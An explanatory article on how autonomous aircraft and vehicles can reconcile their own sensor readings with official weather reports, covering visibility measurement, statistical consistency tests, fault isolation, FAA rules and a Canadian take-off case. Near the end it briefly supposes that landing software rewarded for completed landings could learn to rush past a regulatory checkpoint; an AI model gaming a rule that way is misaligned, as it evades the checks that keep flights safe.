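# When an Autonomous System's Sensors Disagree with Official Measurements

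## What counts as an official measurement, and what does it mean for a sensor to disagree with it?

Aircraft, drones and driverless cars get information about the conditions around them from official measurements and from their own sensors. An official measurement is a reading, report or warning from a body that the law or the operator's own rules recognise as authoritative, such as a national weather service. A system's own sensors are the instruments it carries and the software that interprets them. The two sources usually agree closely enough that nobody has to choose between them. When they don't, the system needs a rule for which one to act on. Most of the existing rules come from aviation, where regulators wrote them for human pilots.

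Suppose an aircraft with no pilot is nearing an airport. The latest weather report puts visibility below the minimum for landing, but the aircraft's forward cameras show the whole runway. In the reverse case, the report gives ample visibility, but the cameras show fog where the runway should be. Deference means acting on the official measurement even when the system's own sensors disagree with it. An aircraft that defers would turn away in the first case and fly into fog in the second. Whether that is sensible depends partly on what the airport measured. Aviation uses "visibility" for several different quantities, and none of the reported ones exactly matches the view from an approaching aircraft.

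### How an airport arrives at its figure

US federal aviation regulations define ground visibility partly by who reports it. In the eCFR's *General definitions*, as in force in July 2026, it is the prevailing horizontal visibility near the earth's surface that the National Weather Service or an accredited observer reports. An aircraft's camera could measure visibility through the same air more precisely, but its reading would not count as ground visibility under this definition.

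Official standing therefore comes from a procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, states in its *AIM* (2015), an information manual for pilots, that only the federal government can approve a source of weather observations. The Office of the Federal Coordinator for Meteorological Services' *Federal Meteorological Handbook No. 1* (2019) sets the standards. Observers must hold a certificate, which requires training and distance vision of at least 20/30 in one eye. Stations need approval for their instruments and their placement. The handbook also forbids more than one official observation for a location at any one time. This procedure determines which figure is official but doesn't guarantee that the figure is right.

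At many airports a machine makes the observation. The Automated Surface Observing System (ASOS), a network the National Weather Service runs with the FAA and the Department of Defense, estimates visibility from scattered light. The weather service's *Visibility Sensor* describes a xenon lamp that flashes twice a second and a detector, set at an angle to the beam, that picks up only the light that droplets or particles scatter forward. More scattered light means lower visibility. The instrument samples 0.75 cubic feet of air, about 21 litres, every 30 seconds.

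To make so small a sample stand for an airport, the software averages the one-minute values from the past ten minutes. It uses a harmonic mean:

V = 10 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/v₁₀)

where v₁ to v₁₀ are the one-minute values. Low values dominate this kind of average. If visibility drops at a stroke from 10 miles to half a mile, two foggy minutes are enough to bring V down to about 2.1 miles, where an ordinary average would still give 8.1. The same arithmetic works against an aircraft arriving just after the fog has lifted. Eight minutes into clear air, the two foggy minutes left in the window still hold V at 2.1 miles.

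Other reporting rules are similarly cautious. A value exactly halfway between two reportable steps is rounded down. Some airports have a second sensor, two to four miles from the main one, where fog tends to arrive first. Only the main sensor, near the touchdown zone of the primary instrument runway, supplies the visibility in the body of the report. The second sensor's value appears as a remark only if it is under 3 miles and at least half a mile lower than the main reading, so the report never shows better visibility at the second site.

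A human observer instead looks around the whole horizon, using landmarks at known distances, and finds the greatest distance visible across at least half of the circle. The half need not be continuous. That distance is the prevailing visibility, so conditions can be much worse across nearly half the horizon, including the part that contains the approach. The *ASOS Guide for Pilots* explains that an observer averages visibility over space at a fixed time, while the automated station averages it over time at a fixed place. According to the guide, the two methods give similar results within their limits. They can differ most when fog is patchy. The FAA's *Order JO 7900.5E* (2020) also allows a certified observer to add to the automated report and take responsibility for all of it. A report that no person has checked carries the word AUTO.

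Pilots receive the visibility figure in a METAR, the standard coded weather report for an airport. American stations issue one every hour, and an unscheduled report, a SPECI, when conditions change enough. The FAA's *Surface Weather Observing* (2021) sets the visibility thresholds for a SPECI at 3 miles, 2 miles, 1 mile, half a mile and a quarter of a mile, plus the lowest published minimum for an instrument approach if that is different. A fall from 9 miles to 4 crosses none of the fixed thresholds and may not be reported until the next hourly METAR. The visibility in a report can also be up to 10 minutes old when issued by an automated station, and up to 15 at a manual one. Many observers have other duties, and the FAA accepts that they cannot catch every change as it happens. ASOS produces minute-by-minute observations, which some airports broadcast by radio, so an aircraft that relies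 on the last METAR may be using older information than the airport has.

### Runway visual range and flight visibility

When visibility is poor, an airport may also report runway visual range (RVR), which is estimated from instrument readings. eCFR's *Definitions*, from the federal rules on air navigation facilities, describes RVR as the horizontal distance a pilot will see "down the runway from the approach end". The sensor should be within 500 feet of the runway's centreline and 1,000 feet of its threshold, so RVR is far more local than prevailing visibility. Some RVR sensors measure how much light gets through a path of known length. Others, which the FAA's *AIM* (2023) describes as mounted on 14-foot poles, use forward scatter, like the ASOS instrument. A METAR includes RVR when prevailing visibility is 1 mile or less or the RVR itself is 6,000 feet or less.

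RVR depends on assumptions about human eyesight as well as measurements of the air. The Office of the Federal Coordinator for Meteorological Services lists its inputs as the clarity of the air, the background light, the brightness of the runway lights, and the expected sensitivity of a pilot's eye. Brighter lights can raise RVR even if the fog doesn't change. Observers who report RVR by hand must assume light setting 5 whatever the actual setting, so the value may be based on brighter lights than those in use. The assumption about eyesight matters more for an aircraft without a pilot. An infrared camera responds to different light than the eye does, so it may detect a runway at a distance where a person would see nothing, or miss it where a person would still see the lights. An RVR of 1,800 feet can therefore be correct for a person but a poor guide to what the camera will detect.

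Flight visibility is a legal term for how far ahead, on average and measured horizontally, large or conspicuous objects "may be seen and identified" from the cockpit during a flight. By day the test uses unlighted objects, and by night lighted ones. No weather service issues a figure for flight visibility and no standard instrument measures it. *Visibility's variables*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, calls this a "pretty subjective standard", since pilots have no official way to determine the distance to what they see. An earlier AOPA article remarked that what one pilot judges to be three miles, another might judge to be closer to one. People also commonly confuse flight visibility with runway visual range (RVR). FLYING's *RVR is not Visibility* blames the FAA's approach charts, which print values for both as though they were equivalent.

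Applying the definition of flight visibility to a machine takes some interpretation, because it is written for a cockpit with someone or something there to identify objects. Regulators use a separate term, enhanced flight visibility, for what infrared or radar imaging reveals, but that definition requires "a pilot using an enhanced flight vision system", and the system must include a display. Software that finds a runway in a camera image fits neither definition neatly. An operator could set its own test, such as the distance at which the software reliably recognises the runway lights. That would be a reasonable substitute, but a regulator would have to accept it before it counted as flight visibility.

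Viewing angle also makes a difference. An aircraft on final approach looks forward and down, and pilots call how far they can see along that line slant visibility. AOPA considers it more relevant at that stage in poor conditions, but the regulations do not mention it. Observers call fog "shallow" when it is less than 6 feet deep. A camera well above such a layer looks through a short length of it, while a camera at runway level would look through hundreds or thousands of feet. The aircraft in the opening example may therefore have a good picture of the runway even though visibility near the surface is poor.

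### Evidence and permission

An official figure is evidence about the world, such as how clear the air is. It can also determine whether an action is legal, as when a rule permits a landing or take-off only if the reported figure reaches a certain value.

Several FAA rules distinguish between evidence and official information. Some control towers keep a weather radio that sounds public alerts for their county. Under the FAA's *Weather/Visibility*, a set of instructions for air traffic facilities, staff may use these radios to inform people in the building but "must not" use them for any aviation-related purpose, because they are not certified for it. Even an entirely accurate warning from the radio is evidence with no official standing in aviation.

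Official statements can also be advisory. A government briefer who doubts that a flight can keep to visual conditions will tell the pilot that such a flight is "not recommended". This advice deserves weight, but the AIM leaves the final decision to the pilot. By contrast, when a landing minimum refers to reported visibility, the reported value determines whether landing is an option.

The authorities recognise that their own instruments can be wrong or unrepresentative. Under FAA instructions, an observer must supply a substitute reading when a sensor measures correctly where it stands but does not represent conditions in the airport's operating areas. An observer who has reason to doubt a sensor should stop using it until it is repaired. If an RVR reading obviously conflicts with what technicians can see beside the equipment, they report the error to the observer and the reading should not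 be used. People with recognised roles handle these doubts, and the federal handbook gives the observer the final say on whether an instrument is fit for use, an authority that an approaching aircraft does not have over the airport's report.

So a system may doubt an official figure as evidence and still be bound by it as a condition of permission. This can look irrational, since the system would be obeying a number it has good reason to think wrong. The defence is that a rule tied to a single published figure lets controllers and operators know in advance which aircraft may proceed, and keeps the decision away from the party that most wants to land. That argument is fairly strong for refusing permission. It gives no support to using the figure as a reason to continue into visible fog. A reported visibility above the minimum allows a landing without requiring one, and in the reversed case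 the cameras' evidence counts in full. (American law does not always tie permission to the report. At some stages of a flight it looks to the view from the aircraft instead.)

"Disagreement" can therefore mean two things. Two readings disagree about the facts when, even allowing for the error in each, they cannot both be right about the same quantity at the same place and time. Establishing this may take a statistical test. Two readings conflict over action when the aircraft could proceed under one but would have to stop under the other. Correct readings can conflict over action, as with the shallow fog. Readings can also disagree about the facts without conflicting over action. If the station reports 5 miles, the cameras indicate 9 and the minimum for landing is 1, the gap may point to a faulty instrument, but both readings are above the minimum.

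### Four policies and the errors they risk

Let m be the minimum visibility for the landing, O the official figure, and S the estimate from the aircraft's own sensors, converted as far as possible to the same quantity as O. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1. Four simple policies give the following results in the two opening cases.

| Policy | Proceed when | Poor report, clear cameras | Good report, fog in cameras |
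|---|---|---|---|
| The official figure decides | O ≥ m | Stop | Proceed |
| Own sensors decide | S ≥ m | Proceed | Stop |
| The more cautious reading decides | O ≥ m and S ≥ m | Stop | Stop |
| The readings are combined by weight | wO + (1 − w)S ≥ m | Depends on w and the readings | Depends on w and the readings |

A policy can fail by proceeding when conditions are unacceptable (a false go) or by refusing to proceed when they are acceptable (a false stop). Both are judged by the actual condition of the air and runway, regardless of what the report or the cameras indicate. An aircraft that lands in clear air against a binding report therefore breaks a rule but does not commit a false go. If it obeys the report and turns away, it makes a false stop, although that decision may be justified.

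If the official figure decides, any error in the report affects the aircraft's decision. Fog that has arrived since the last observation, or that lies beyond the range of the station's sensor, can produce a false go even when the aircraft's cameras show it clearly. If the reported visibility stays low after the fog has cleared, the result is a false stop. Letting the aircraft's own sensors decide removes these errors but introduces others. The main risk of a false go then comes from a camera that looks down through a thin layer of fog, or from software that misidentifies a runway. A dirty lens or sun glare can cause a false stop. This policy also doesn't account for any rule that ties permission to the report.

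Under the more cautious policy, each source has a veto: it can stop or restrict an action but cannot permit it. A false go can then happen only if both sources wrongly favour going at the same time, while an error in either one is enough for a false stop. But an aircraft in flight cannot halt, so a refusal commits it to another manoeuvre, such as a second approach or a diversion, which has its own risks.

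Weighting falls between the first two policies and becomes one of them when w is 1 or 0. It can help in estimating visibility, because two imperfect readings of the same quantity can give a better estimate than either alone. It is more doubtful as a rule for landing, because one reading that is far too high can raise an ordinary average above the minimum and cause a false go, and one that is far too low can cause a false stop. Choosing w well requires knowing how often each source errs, and in which weather. Where the law requires the reported figure to meet the minimum, the aircraft may not land on a lower figure, whatever weight the cameras are given. The combined estimate can still give the aircraft a reason to turn away when the report would allow it to land.

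## How can a system tell a real conflict from two correct readings?

Two readings of the same condition almost never match exactly. Suppose an airport reports 1,600 m of visibility while an approaching aircraft's sensors indicate 600 m. Both may be working correctly if the station is in clearer air or made its observation before the fog arrived, or one may be faulty. A system can separate these cases by comparing the gap with the normal errors in the two readings. The result depends heavily on how well the designer has estimated those errors.

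### What separates a reading from the truth

A simple model treats each reading as a sum:

reading = true value + instrument error + representativeness error

The true value is the condition at the place and time that matter, such as the visibility along the last kilometre of the approach over the next two minutes. Instrument error comes from the device and its software, for example from electrical noise or a dirty lens. Representativeness error arises because the instrument measured a different place, time or area from the one that matters. *Observation Representativeness Error*, by the Dutch weather institute KNMI, points out that this second kind is not a deficiency of the instrument. KNMI is discussing weather models, which smooth out small fluctuations that instruments register, so even a perfect instrument would differ from the model. By the same logic, a perfect visibility sensor two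 miles from the runway would sometimes give the wrong figure for the runway.

Measurements of sunlight show how large this error can be. *Surface solar radiation* (2024) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in northern China, with 17 instruments in a square 5 km on a side. A satellite product gives one average for such a square. In comparisons with ground readings averaged over 10 minutes, the representativeness error was 13.4% on average and rose to around 32.5% as cloud cover increased. Patchy fog probably causes a similar error in visibility measurements, although these percentages don't apply to it.

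The error also grows with age, at a rate that depends on the quantity being measured. *Sampled Together* (2023) examines this growth in a year of readings from an ocean buoy near the equator. After five hours, the error was about 0.4 °C for both air temperature and the difference between air and sea temperature. That difference averages only −0.76 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so a five-hour-old value is of little use. An aircraft's own sensors can provide much fresher readings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone whose object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, whereas an airport's routine report may be most of an hour old.

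Distance has a less regular effect. *Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026) presents a machine-learning system that estimates the weather between stations. Its temperature error rose slightly with distance from the nearest station, while its precipitation error stayed fairly stable up to about 100 km and then rose noticeably. Fog can cover one end of a runway and leave the other clear, so these results don't mean that a station 100 km away is a good guide to it.

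A system's own sensors have representativeness errors too. *Exploring the characteristics of a vehicle-based temperature dataset* (2021) explains that air temperature can change steeply with height just above a dry road. A car's thermometer may therefore correctly measure air warmer than the air at a weather station's height. The camera looking down through shallow fog has the same kind of problem.

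A designer can estimate the normal size of these errors from past readings by measuring how much two reliable instruments usually differ at a given distance and delay. EUMETNET's *Crowdsourcing PWS Quality Control* (2023), a study of personal weather stations for a network of European weather services, found that most stations close together in flat terrain agreed to within about 1 °C. The study also used Google Earth images of the outlying stations, which helped to explain why some performed badly. A badly placed thermometer can still work properly, so a persistent difference may call for a correction instead of a repair.

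### A test of consistency

Let s and o be the readings from the system's own sensors and the official source. Let σ_s and σ_o be the standard deviations of their instrument errors, and let σ_r be the standard deviation that place and age add to the gap. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the summed variance:

T = (s − o)² / (σ_s² + σ_o² + σ_r²)

If the errors are independent, average out to zero and roughly follow a normal distribution, two correct readings will give a T above 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value above 3.84 is therefore evidence of a real conflict. This threshold is for comparing one quantity. A system that compares two at once, such as wind speed and temperature, needs a version of T that covers both, and its threshold is 5.99.

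Errors in visibility tend to grow with the visibility itself, so the comparison uses natural logarithms. A standard deviation of 0.20 on that scale means an error of roughly 20%. In the airport example, ln 1,600 − ln 600 is 0.98, and its square is 0.96. The table gives the result for two different reports of 1,600 m. All the standard deviations are illustrative assumptions.

| | Older report from elsewhere at the airport | Fresh report from beside the runway |
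|---|---|---|
| Own sensors, σ_s | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Station instrument, σ_o | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Place and age, σ_r | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Summed variance | 0.30 | 0.0725 |
| T | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Result at the 3.84 threshold | No proven conflict | Real conflict |

The ordinary errors of two working instruments are enough to explain a gap of 1,000 m with the older report, but not with the fresh one, because working instruments would then produce a T that large less than once in 3,000 comparisons.

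"No proven conflict" is a weak result because, with a place-and-age error (σ_r) of 0.50, the test flags two readings only if they differ by a factor of about 2.9. A station could report twice the true visibility without exceeding that threshold. The result also depends on the assumed error. If σ_r were 0.44, the same two readings would count as a conflict. An operator could reduce alarms by assuming a larger error, which is a good reason to take σ_r from past data and have someone else check it.

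When the readings are consistent, the system can combine them by inverse-variance weighting, which weights each reading by 1 divided by its variance. This supplies a value for the weight w from the earlier comparison of policies. The own sensors have a variance of 0.04. The older report has 0.26, because it carries both the station's error and the error from place and age. The own sensors therefore get about 87% of the weight and the report 13%:

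ln V = 0.87 × ln 600 + 0.13 × ln 1,600

This gives a V of about 680 m. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.19, slightly smaller than that of the aircraft's own sensors alone, and its 95% range runs from about 475 to 985 m. A landing minimum of 800 m would fall inside that range, so the two readings could be consistent and still leave it uncertain whether visibility was good enough.

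The same formula applied to the fresh report gives about 1,030 m, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. This estimate matches neither source, although it looks more precise than the earlier one. Visibility is near 600 m if the cameras are right and near 1,600 m if the station is right. Inverse-variance weighting assumes that both readings are sound, and the test has given strong evidence against that. The system should keep the two figures separate and work out which one to distrust.

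### Which source to suspect

Suppose a fault affects the own sensors on 1 approach in 100 and the official measurement on 1 in 1,000, again as assumed figures. If the faults are independent and exactly one source has failed, the probability that it is the own sensors is

(0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

The calculation also assumes that either fault would be equally likely to produce the observed gap, an assumption that a more careful version would drop. A dirty lens, for instance, usually makes a camera read low, so it is a more likely cause of a low reading than a high one. The fault rates should also match the weather at the time, since a camera that rarely fails on clear days may fail often in fog.

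At the same rates, most alarms from the 3.84 threshold would be false. About 1.1 pairs of readings in 100 would contain a fault, while chance alone would push nearly 5 sound pairs in 100 over the threshold. Even if the test caught every fault, fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine. A threshold of 10.83, which sound pairs exceed once in 1,000 comparisons, would produce far fewer false alarms but miss more small faults. The value of 13.3 in the second example exceeds both thresholds.

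A third source can reverse the conclusion about which reading is wrong. Suppose another aircraft has just landed and its sensors also indicated about 600 m. Assume this would happen 95% of the time if the first aircraft's sensors were right, and 2% of the time if they were wrong. Before the new reading, the odds that the first aircraft's sensors were at fault were about 10.1 to 1. Multiplying by 0.02/0.95 reduces them to about 0.21 to 1, a probability of about 18%. The official measurement is now more likely to be wrong, despite its much lower fault rate. Whether 18% is low enough to act on depends on how serious each possible mistake would be.

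### Why two sources can't locate a fault

Satellite navigation has a well-developed version of this problem. A receiver needs measured distances to at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses any additional satellites to check the result. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that with five satellites RAIM may detect a large position error but can't identify which satellite caused it, while with six or more it may identify the faulty one.

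A receiver needs five satellites to detect a wrong distance and six to identify which satellite it came from. Four distances always fit some position, even if one of them is badly wrong. With five, the receiver can detect that the distances don't fit together, but it can't tell which one is wrong, because the other four fit whichever one it drops. With six, dropping one leaves five, which is enough for a check. Only the group without the faulty satellite passes, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and continue with the rest.

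This works for a single fault when the satellites are well spread across the sky. The National Academies caution that both abilities depend on the satellites' geometry. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* gives the same counts of four, five and six, and notes that one constellation, such as GPS, provides only about five to ten measurements at a given location, while four would provide 25 to 35. A receiver that uses one constellation may therefore be able to detect a fault but not exclude it.

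In its slides, the FAA (2009) lists altitude from a pressure altimeter as a substitute for one satellite. With that altitude, a receiver needs four satellites to detect a fault and five to exclude it. The altimeter relies on a pressure setting from the ground, so an official measurement can help an aircraft check its own navigation.

Because visibility is a single unknown, one reading is enough to estimate it, two can reveal a conflict, and three can show which reading is out of line. An aircraft with only a weather report and its own cameras is like the receiver with five satellites: it can detect a conflict but cannot tell which source is wrong. The 91% in the example came entirely from the assumed fault rates, since the two readings gave no reason to prefer either source. A single reading from a third source could therefore overturn that choice.

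Newer forms of integrity monitoring make the assumptions explicit. Blanch (2012) describes an advanced version of RAIM in which the receiver gets a message stating the normal error sizes and the probability that one or more satellites are faulty. The runway calculation uses the same two quantities. A METAR includes neither, so anyone testing it against an aircraft's sensors has to find them elsewhere.

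### Looking for faults without a second source

A system can also gather evidence about its own sensors, which can matter when no outside reading is available. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which came down hard in June 2025 after its laser range finder began to give wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres. The paper's method is meant to identify such faults without duplicate sensors.

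The method runs six reliability tests on the camera's output. They cover the number of features the software detects, how many stay still between frames, the camera's own motion, image sharpness, the apparent movement of the scene, and the change in estimated position between frames. For each possible fault, the software predicts the six results that fault would produce. It then compares the predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault by Bayes' rule, as in the runway example.

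The passive version only monitors, while an active version also picks movements that should make the possible faults easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. How easy they are to tell apart is measured by how much the predicted test results differ between faults and from normal operation. If two faults would look the same from the robot's current angle, the robot turns until they would look different.

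Han and colleagues tested the active and passive versions in a simulation of a spacecraft photographing an asteroid. The faults were unwanted camera rotation, a broken lens that produced random pixels, and a region too dark or too bright to show much detail. When the faults were severe, every method identified them within 0.4 seconds, including a simple one with fixed thresholds. When the faults were mild, only the active method succeeded. The passive version missed the mild rotation fault, the fixed thresholds gave results that varied with the scene, and random movements were less effective than chosen ones.

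The case for moving on purpose is therefore strongest for small faults, which a consistency test is likely to miss. The evidence is still limited to simulation, and the method assumes only one fault at a time. An aircraft close to landing also has little freedom to manoeuvre to diagnose a fault. A drone with a movable camera has more, and could check the camera against a landmark at a known distance, much as a human weather observer uses landmarks.

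### When two sources share an error

All the calculations so far treat errors as independent. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules for combining the yes-or-no decisions of many sensors, such as majority voting or requiring every sensor to agree. Its basic model also assumes that observations are independent given the true state. This assumption often fails because a single fault or condition, called a common cause, causes errors in two sources at once.

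The consistency test cannot detect an error that both sources share. If both overestimate visibility by half, the error cancels out of the difference between them and T stays small, so their agreement is falsely reassuring. Shared errors can affect fault probabilities just as much. In the runway example, suppose the third source is a second camera behind the same dirty window instead of a sensor on another aircraft. If the first camera is wrong, the second might agree with it 60% of the time instead of 2%. The probability that the aircraft's own sensors are at fault then falls only from 91% to about 86%, whereas an independent source lowered it to 18%.

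Sources that seem separate can also share errors. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) compares visibility reports from ships with estimates based on a weather model, and attributes part of the error to both sources together. It interprets this shared error as a mixture of spurious correlation and flaws in the equations that relate the two sources. It is hard to tell from this how much error two real instruments would share, but the analysis could not treat the errors as entirely separate even though a ship's observer and a computer model have little in common.

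Shared errors also make a combined estimate look too precise. Two readings with a standard deviation of 0.20 each give a combined value of 0.14 if they are independent. If they share the whole of their error, the second reading adds nothing and the correct value is still 0.20. Covariance intersection is a way of combining readings when nobody knows how much error they share. For one quantity, with readings a and b and variances P_a and P_b, it takes

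1/P = ω/P_a + (1 − ω)/P_b

x = P × (ωa/P_a + (1 − ω)b/P_b)

where ω lies between 0 and 1. Because ω and 1 − ω add up to 1, the formula never counts the same information twice. The stated variance P is then safe for any amount of shared error, provided that P_a and P_b are themselves honest. A faulty sensor breaks that condition, so covariance intersection is no substitute for the consistency test.

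This method makes the combined estimate less precise. With ω at one half, the older report and the cameras still combine to about 680 m, but the standard deviation rises from 0.19 to 0.26, which is worse than the cameras alone. For a single quantity, using only the better source gives the smallest variance. The method is more useful when sources are good at different things, as when a laser scanner measures an object's position well and radar measures its speed well.

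*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes software for driverless cars that combines several of these techniques. The software merges detections from cameras, radar and laser scanners, giving more weight to sources with smaller errors and better track records. Where one source already contains another's data, it switches to covariance intersection. It also marks an attribute as uncertain when a reading lies too far from the combined value. In tests on two public driving datasets, the software reached about 98% agreement on the attributes of objects. This consistency is useful to the language model that reasons over the result, but it doesn't show that the readings are correct, because sources that share an error also agree.

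Their check for conflict is less suitable for comparing a car's sensors with an outside report. It measures each reading's distance from the combined value and judges that distance by the combined value's uncertainty, without including the reading's own. For the older report in the runway example, with equal reliability weights, this would give a statistic of about 10 instead of 3.2. At the 3.84 threshold, the check would flag more than a quarter of pairs of correct readings with those error sizes. The omission matters less among a car's own sensors, which observe the same object at nearly the same instant. It would cause many false alarms with weather reports or roadside messages, which can have much larger errors because they describe a different place or an earlier time.

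### A patented design for aircraft

*Weather data de-conflicting and correction system* (2018) is a US patent for a system that compares a crewed or uncrewed aircraft's own weather data with data from a remote service. The inventors filed it in 2016, and the European Patent Office lists a 2020 European patent under the same title.

The system first finds data from both sources that cover overlapping airspace and times. It then checks whether they differ by more than a threshold, which the operator may set and which can change with the expected measurement error. If the difference is below the threshold, the system marks the data as consistent. Otherwise, it judges which source is more likely to be right by comparing their distance from the weather, the age, resolution and noise of their data, and whether other storms block their view. According to the patent, ground radar data can be ten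 minutes or more late. If one source is clearly better, the system uses it and warns against the other. If neither is, it can display both as inconsistent or produce a weighted average.

In one of the patent's examples, an aircraft is flying at 35,000 feet near Phoenix, Arizona. The remote service supplies two coded forecasts, for 34,000 and 39,000 feet. Decoding the forecasts and interpolating between them gives a wind from 250 degrees at about 58 knots and a temperature of about −56 °C. The aircraft measures a steady wind from 160 degrees at 60 knots and a temperature of −55 °C. The speeds and temperatures nearly match, but the wind directions differ by 90 degrees. The system gives priority to the aircraft's data because they are local and recent. Averaging the two winds equally would give about 42 knots from roughly 205 degrees, which matches neither source.

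The weighted average is the weakest part of the design. In another example, the aircraft's radar places a storm close to the flight path and the remote data place it farther away. If the system can't determine which is correct, it may draw the storm at a point in between. That could mark clear air as dangerous and the real storm as clear. Displaying both positions would be safer, and an uncrewed aircraft could avoid both if it had room. Averaging makes sense for differences within normal error, but the system averages only after finding that the difference is larger than that.

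Preferring nearby, recent data is reasonable for wind at the aircraft's own position, but it isn't a general rule. Ground echoes on an aircraft's radar can look like weather, so the system in the Honeywell patent *Systems and methods for using nexrad information to verify weather radar information* (Bunch, Christianson and Grove, 2011) checks ground-based radar data for the same location to confirm that an echo is weather. In another application at the European Patent Office, a ground station requests the weather at a given point from a vehicle. The vehicle calculates a confidence level based partly on its distance to that point, and uses it to decide whether to send its data.

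Exchanging data in this way can also create shared errors. In the 2018 patent, the aircraft sends its corrected data to the remote service, which may include them in later updates. If the aircraft then compares its sensors with an update, it may partly be comparing them with their own earlier readings. The patent allows the service to seek confirmation from other aircraft before accepting a correction, which would help, but the aircraft would still need to know which readings went into the update before treating agreement as independent evidence.

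## When does aviation law follow reported visibility, and when the view from the aircraft?

A flight isn't always free to act on the visibility reading that is more likely to be right, even when fault rates or a third source suggest which one that is. Under aviation law, which reading counts depends on the stage of flight. In the United States, an airline flight on an instrument approach needs an official report of acceptable visibility to begin the last few miles, and then acceptable visibility from the cockpit to land. A private flight needs only acceptable visibility from the cockpit.

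Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot stays in weather clear enough to fly by sight. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the aircraft may fly through cloud and follow a published instrument approach to the runway. Each approach has a minimum visibility. The last segment of an approach usually starts at the final approach fix, a set point some miles from the runway, and leads down to the decision height. There, the pilot continues if they can see enough and otherwise climbs away in a missed approach. Approaches without vertical guidance have a minimum descent altitude instead, which works in much the same way, so "decision height" here refers to both.

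The rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 91 covers flights in general, including private ones. Part 121 adds rules for airlines, and part 135 adds rules for charter and commuter flights. The table shows whether the law follows reported visibility or the view from the aircraft at each stage of an instrument flight to an American airport. It leaves out special sensors and a few exceptions.

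| Stage | Private flight | Charter or commuter flight | Airline flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | No set minimum | Official report | Official report |
| Start of the approach | No reported minimum | Official report | No reported minimum yet |
| Passing the final approach fix | No reported minimum | Official report | Official report |
| Bad report after the fix | May continue to decision height | May continue to decision height | May continue to decision height |
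| Decision height to touchdown | Flight visibility | Flight visibility | Flight visibility |

### Dispatch and take-off

Section 121.613, in eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, lets an airline dispatch an instrument flight only if weather reports, forecasts or a combination of them indicate acceptable conditions at the expected time of arrival. The aircraft's own sensors cannot help at this stage because the destination is out of their range. To allow for forecast error, the rules require a domestic flight to name an alternate airport unless the forecast shows a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least 3 miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after. Where the landing minimum is half a mile, the forecast visibility must therefore be at least six times the minimum for the airline to omit an alternate.

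The pilot's or dispatcher's judgement can also stop a flight. They sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. Once it is under way, the pilot may not continue towards the destination if either of them thinks it unsafe, unless the pilot sees no safer course. Neither can override a bad forecast with their own more favourable view of the weather.

Under section 121.651, whether an airline flight may take off on instruments depends on the officially reported weather. Where an airport has no take-off minimums, section 91.175, in eCFR's *Takeoff and landing under IFR*, sets a default visibility of 1 mile for aircraft with one or two engines and half a mile for those with more. The section's take-off minimums apply only to commercial operators, not to private flights.

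A Canadian case shows that take-off rules can put reported visibility ahead of what the crew sees from the runway. In *Review Determination*, Eberhard (1991) decided the case, which concerned an Air Ontario flight that left London, Ontario, in fog in August 1989, for Canada's Civil Aviation Tribunal. The regulations of the time set take-off visibility by runway visual range (RVR), or by reported ground visibility if there was no usable RVR. The pilot's own observation counted only if neither was available.

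The airline's minimum visibility for takeoff was a quarter of a mile. The runway had no RVR report, and the official ground visibility was zero. The crew waited for about an hour, then taxied the length of the runway to check the fog. The captain, Ron Stewart, put the visibility at half a mile. His first officer counted eight or nine runway lights, which he took to be 200 feet apart, and estimated the visibility at about 1,600 feet. Stewart took off. In the next official report, 27 minutes later, visibility was reported as a quarter of a mile.

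Stewart pointed to a condition in the airline's authorisation that the captain be satisfied that the "required visibility" existed. Eberhard held that this meant reported visibility, so the condition did not let the captain override the report. He accepted that the crew had acted on what they saw but upheld a $200 penalty. He also cited a 1987 ruling that another captain, Joseph René Savard, could not substitute his own observation for a reported RVR.

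The crew may well have been right about the fog, and obeying the report would then have been a false stop. But a false stop on the ground causes little more than delay, so deferring to the report is easier to defend there than in the air. An autonomous aircraft also shouldn't treat a take-off clearance as confirmation that the visibility is legal. The controller in this case cleared the flight although the official visibility was below the airport's published minimum, because his instructions were to issue a clearance if traffic allowed and file a report afterwards. The American take-off rule likewise applies "notwithstanding any clearance" from air traffic control.

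### The final approach fix

Charter and commuter flights face the earliest check of reported weather. Under section 135.225, in eCFR's *IFR*, the pilot may not begin an instrument approach unless the latest report shows conditions at or above the landing minimums, and the same test applies again at the start of the final segment. An airline flight can begin an approach when the reported weather is below the minimums, but section 121.651 bars it from continuing past the final approach fix, where it can wait for a better report.

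A private flight can continue an approach to decision height whatever the reported visibility, a practice pilots call a "look-see". The FAA proposed to ban this practice in 1972 and withdrew the proposal in 1975 after objections, according to its *Takeoff and Landing Minimums* (1981), the rule that shaped much of the present system.

If an airline flight has already passed the fix when a bad report arrives, it may continue to decision height. Before 1981, an aircraft on an approach without vertical guidance could continue only if it had already reached its minimum descent altitude. The FAA believed that some crews were descending faster than normal to reach that altitude before a bad report could stop them, so it moved the cut-off back to the fix to remove the incentive. A similar rule for software is likely to create the same problem, since a planner rewarded for completed landings could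 learn to hurry past a checkpoint.

The airline rule, section 121.655, also specifies which official visibility figure applies. The figure in the main body of the latest weather report applies unless the report also gives an RVR or runway visibility for the runway in use. In that case, the runway figure applies to take-offs, landings and straight-in approaches on that runway. If an approach has an RVR minimum but the airport reports no RVR, the minimum is converted to ground visibility using a table in section 91.175, where 2,400 feet becomes half a mile.

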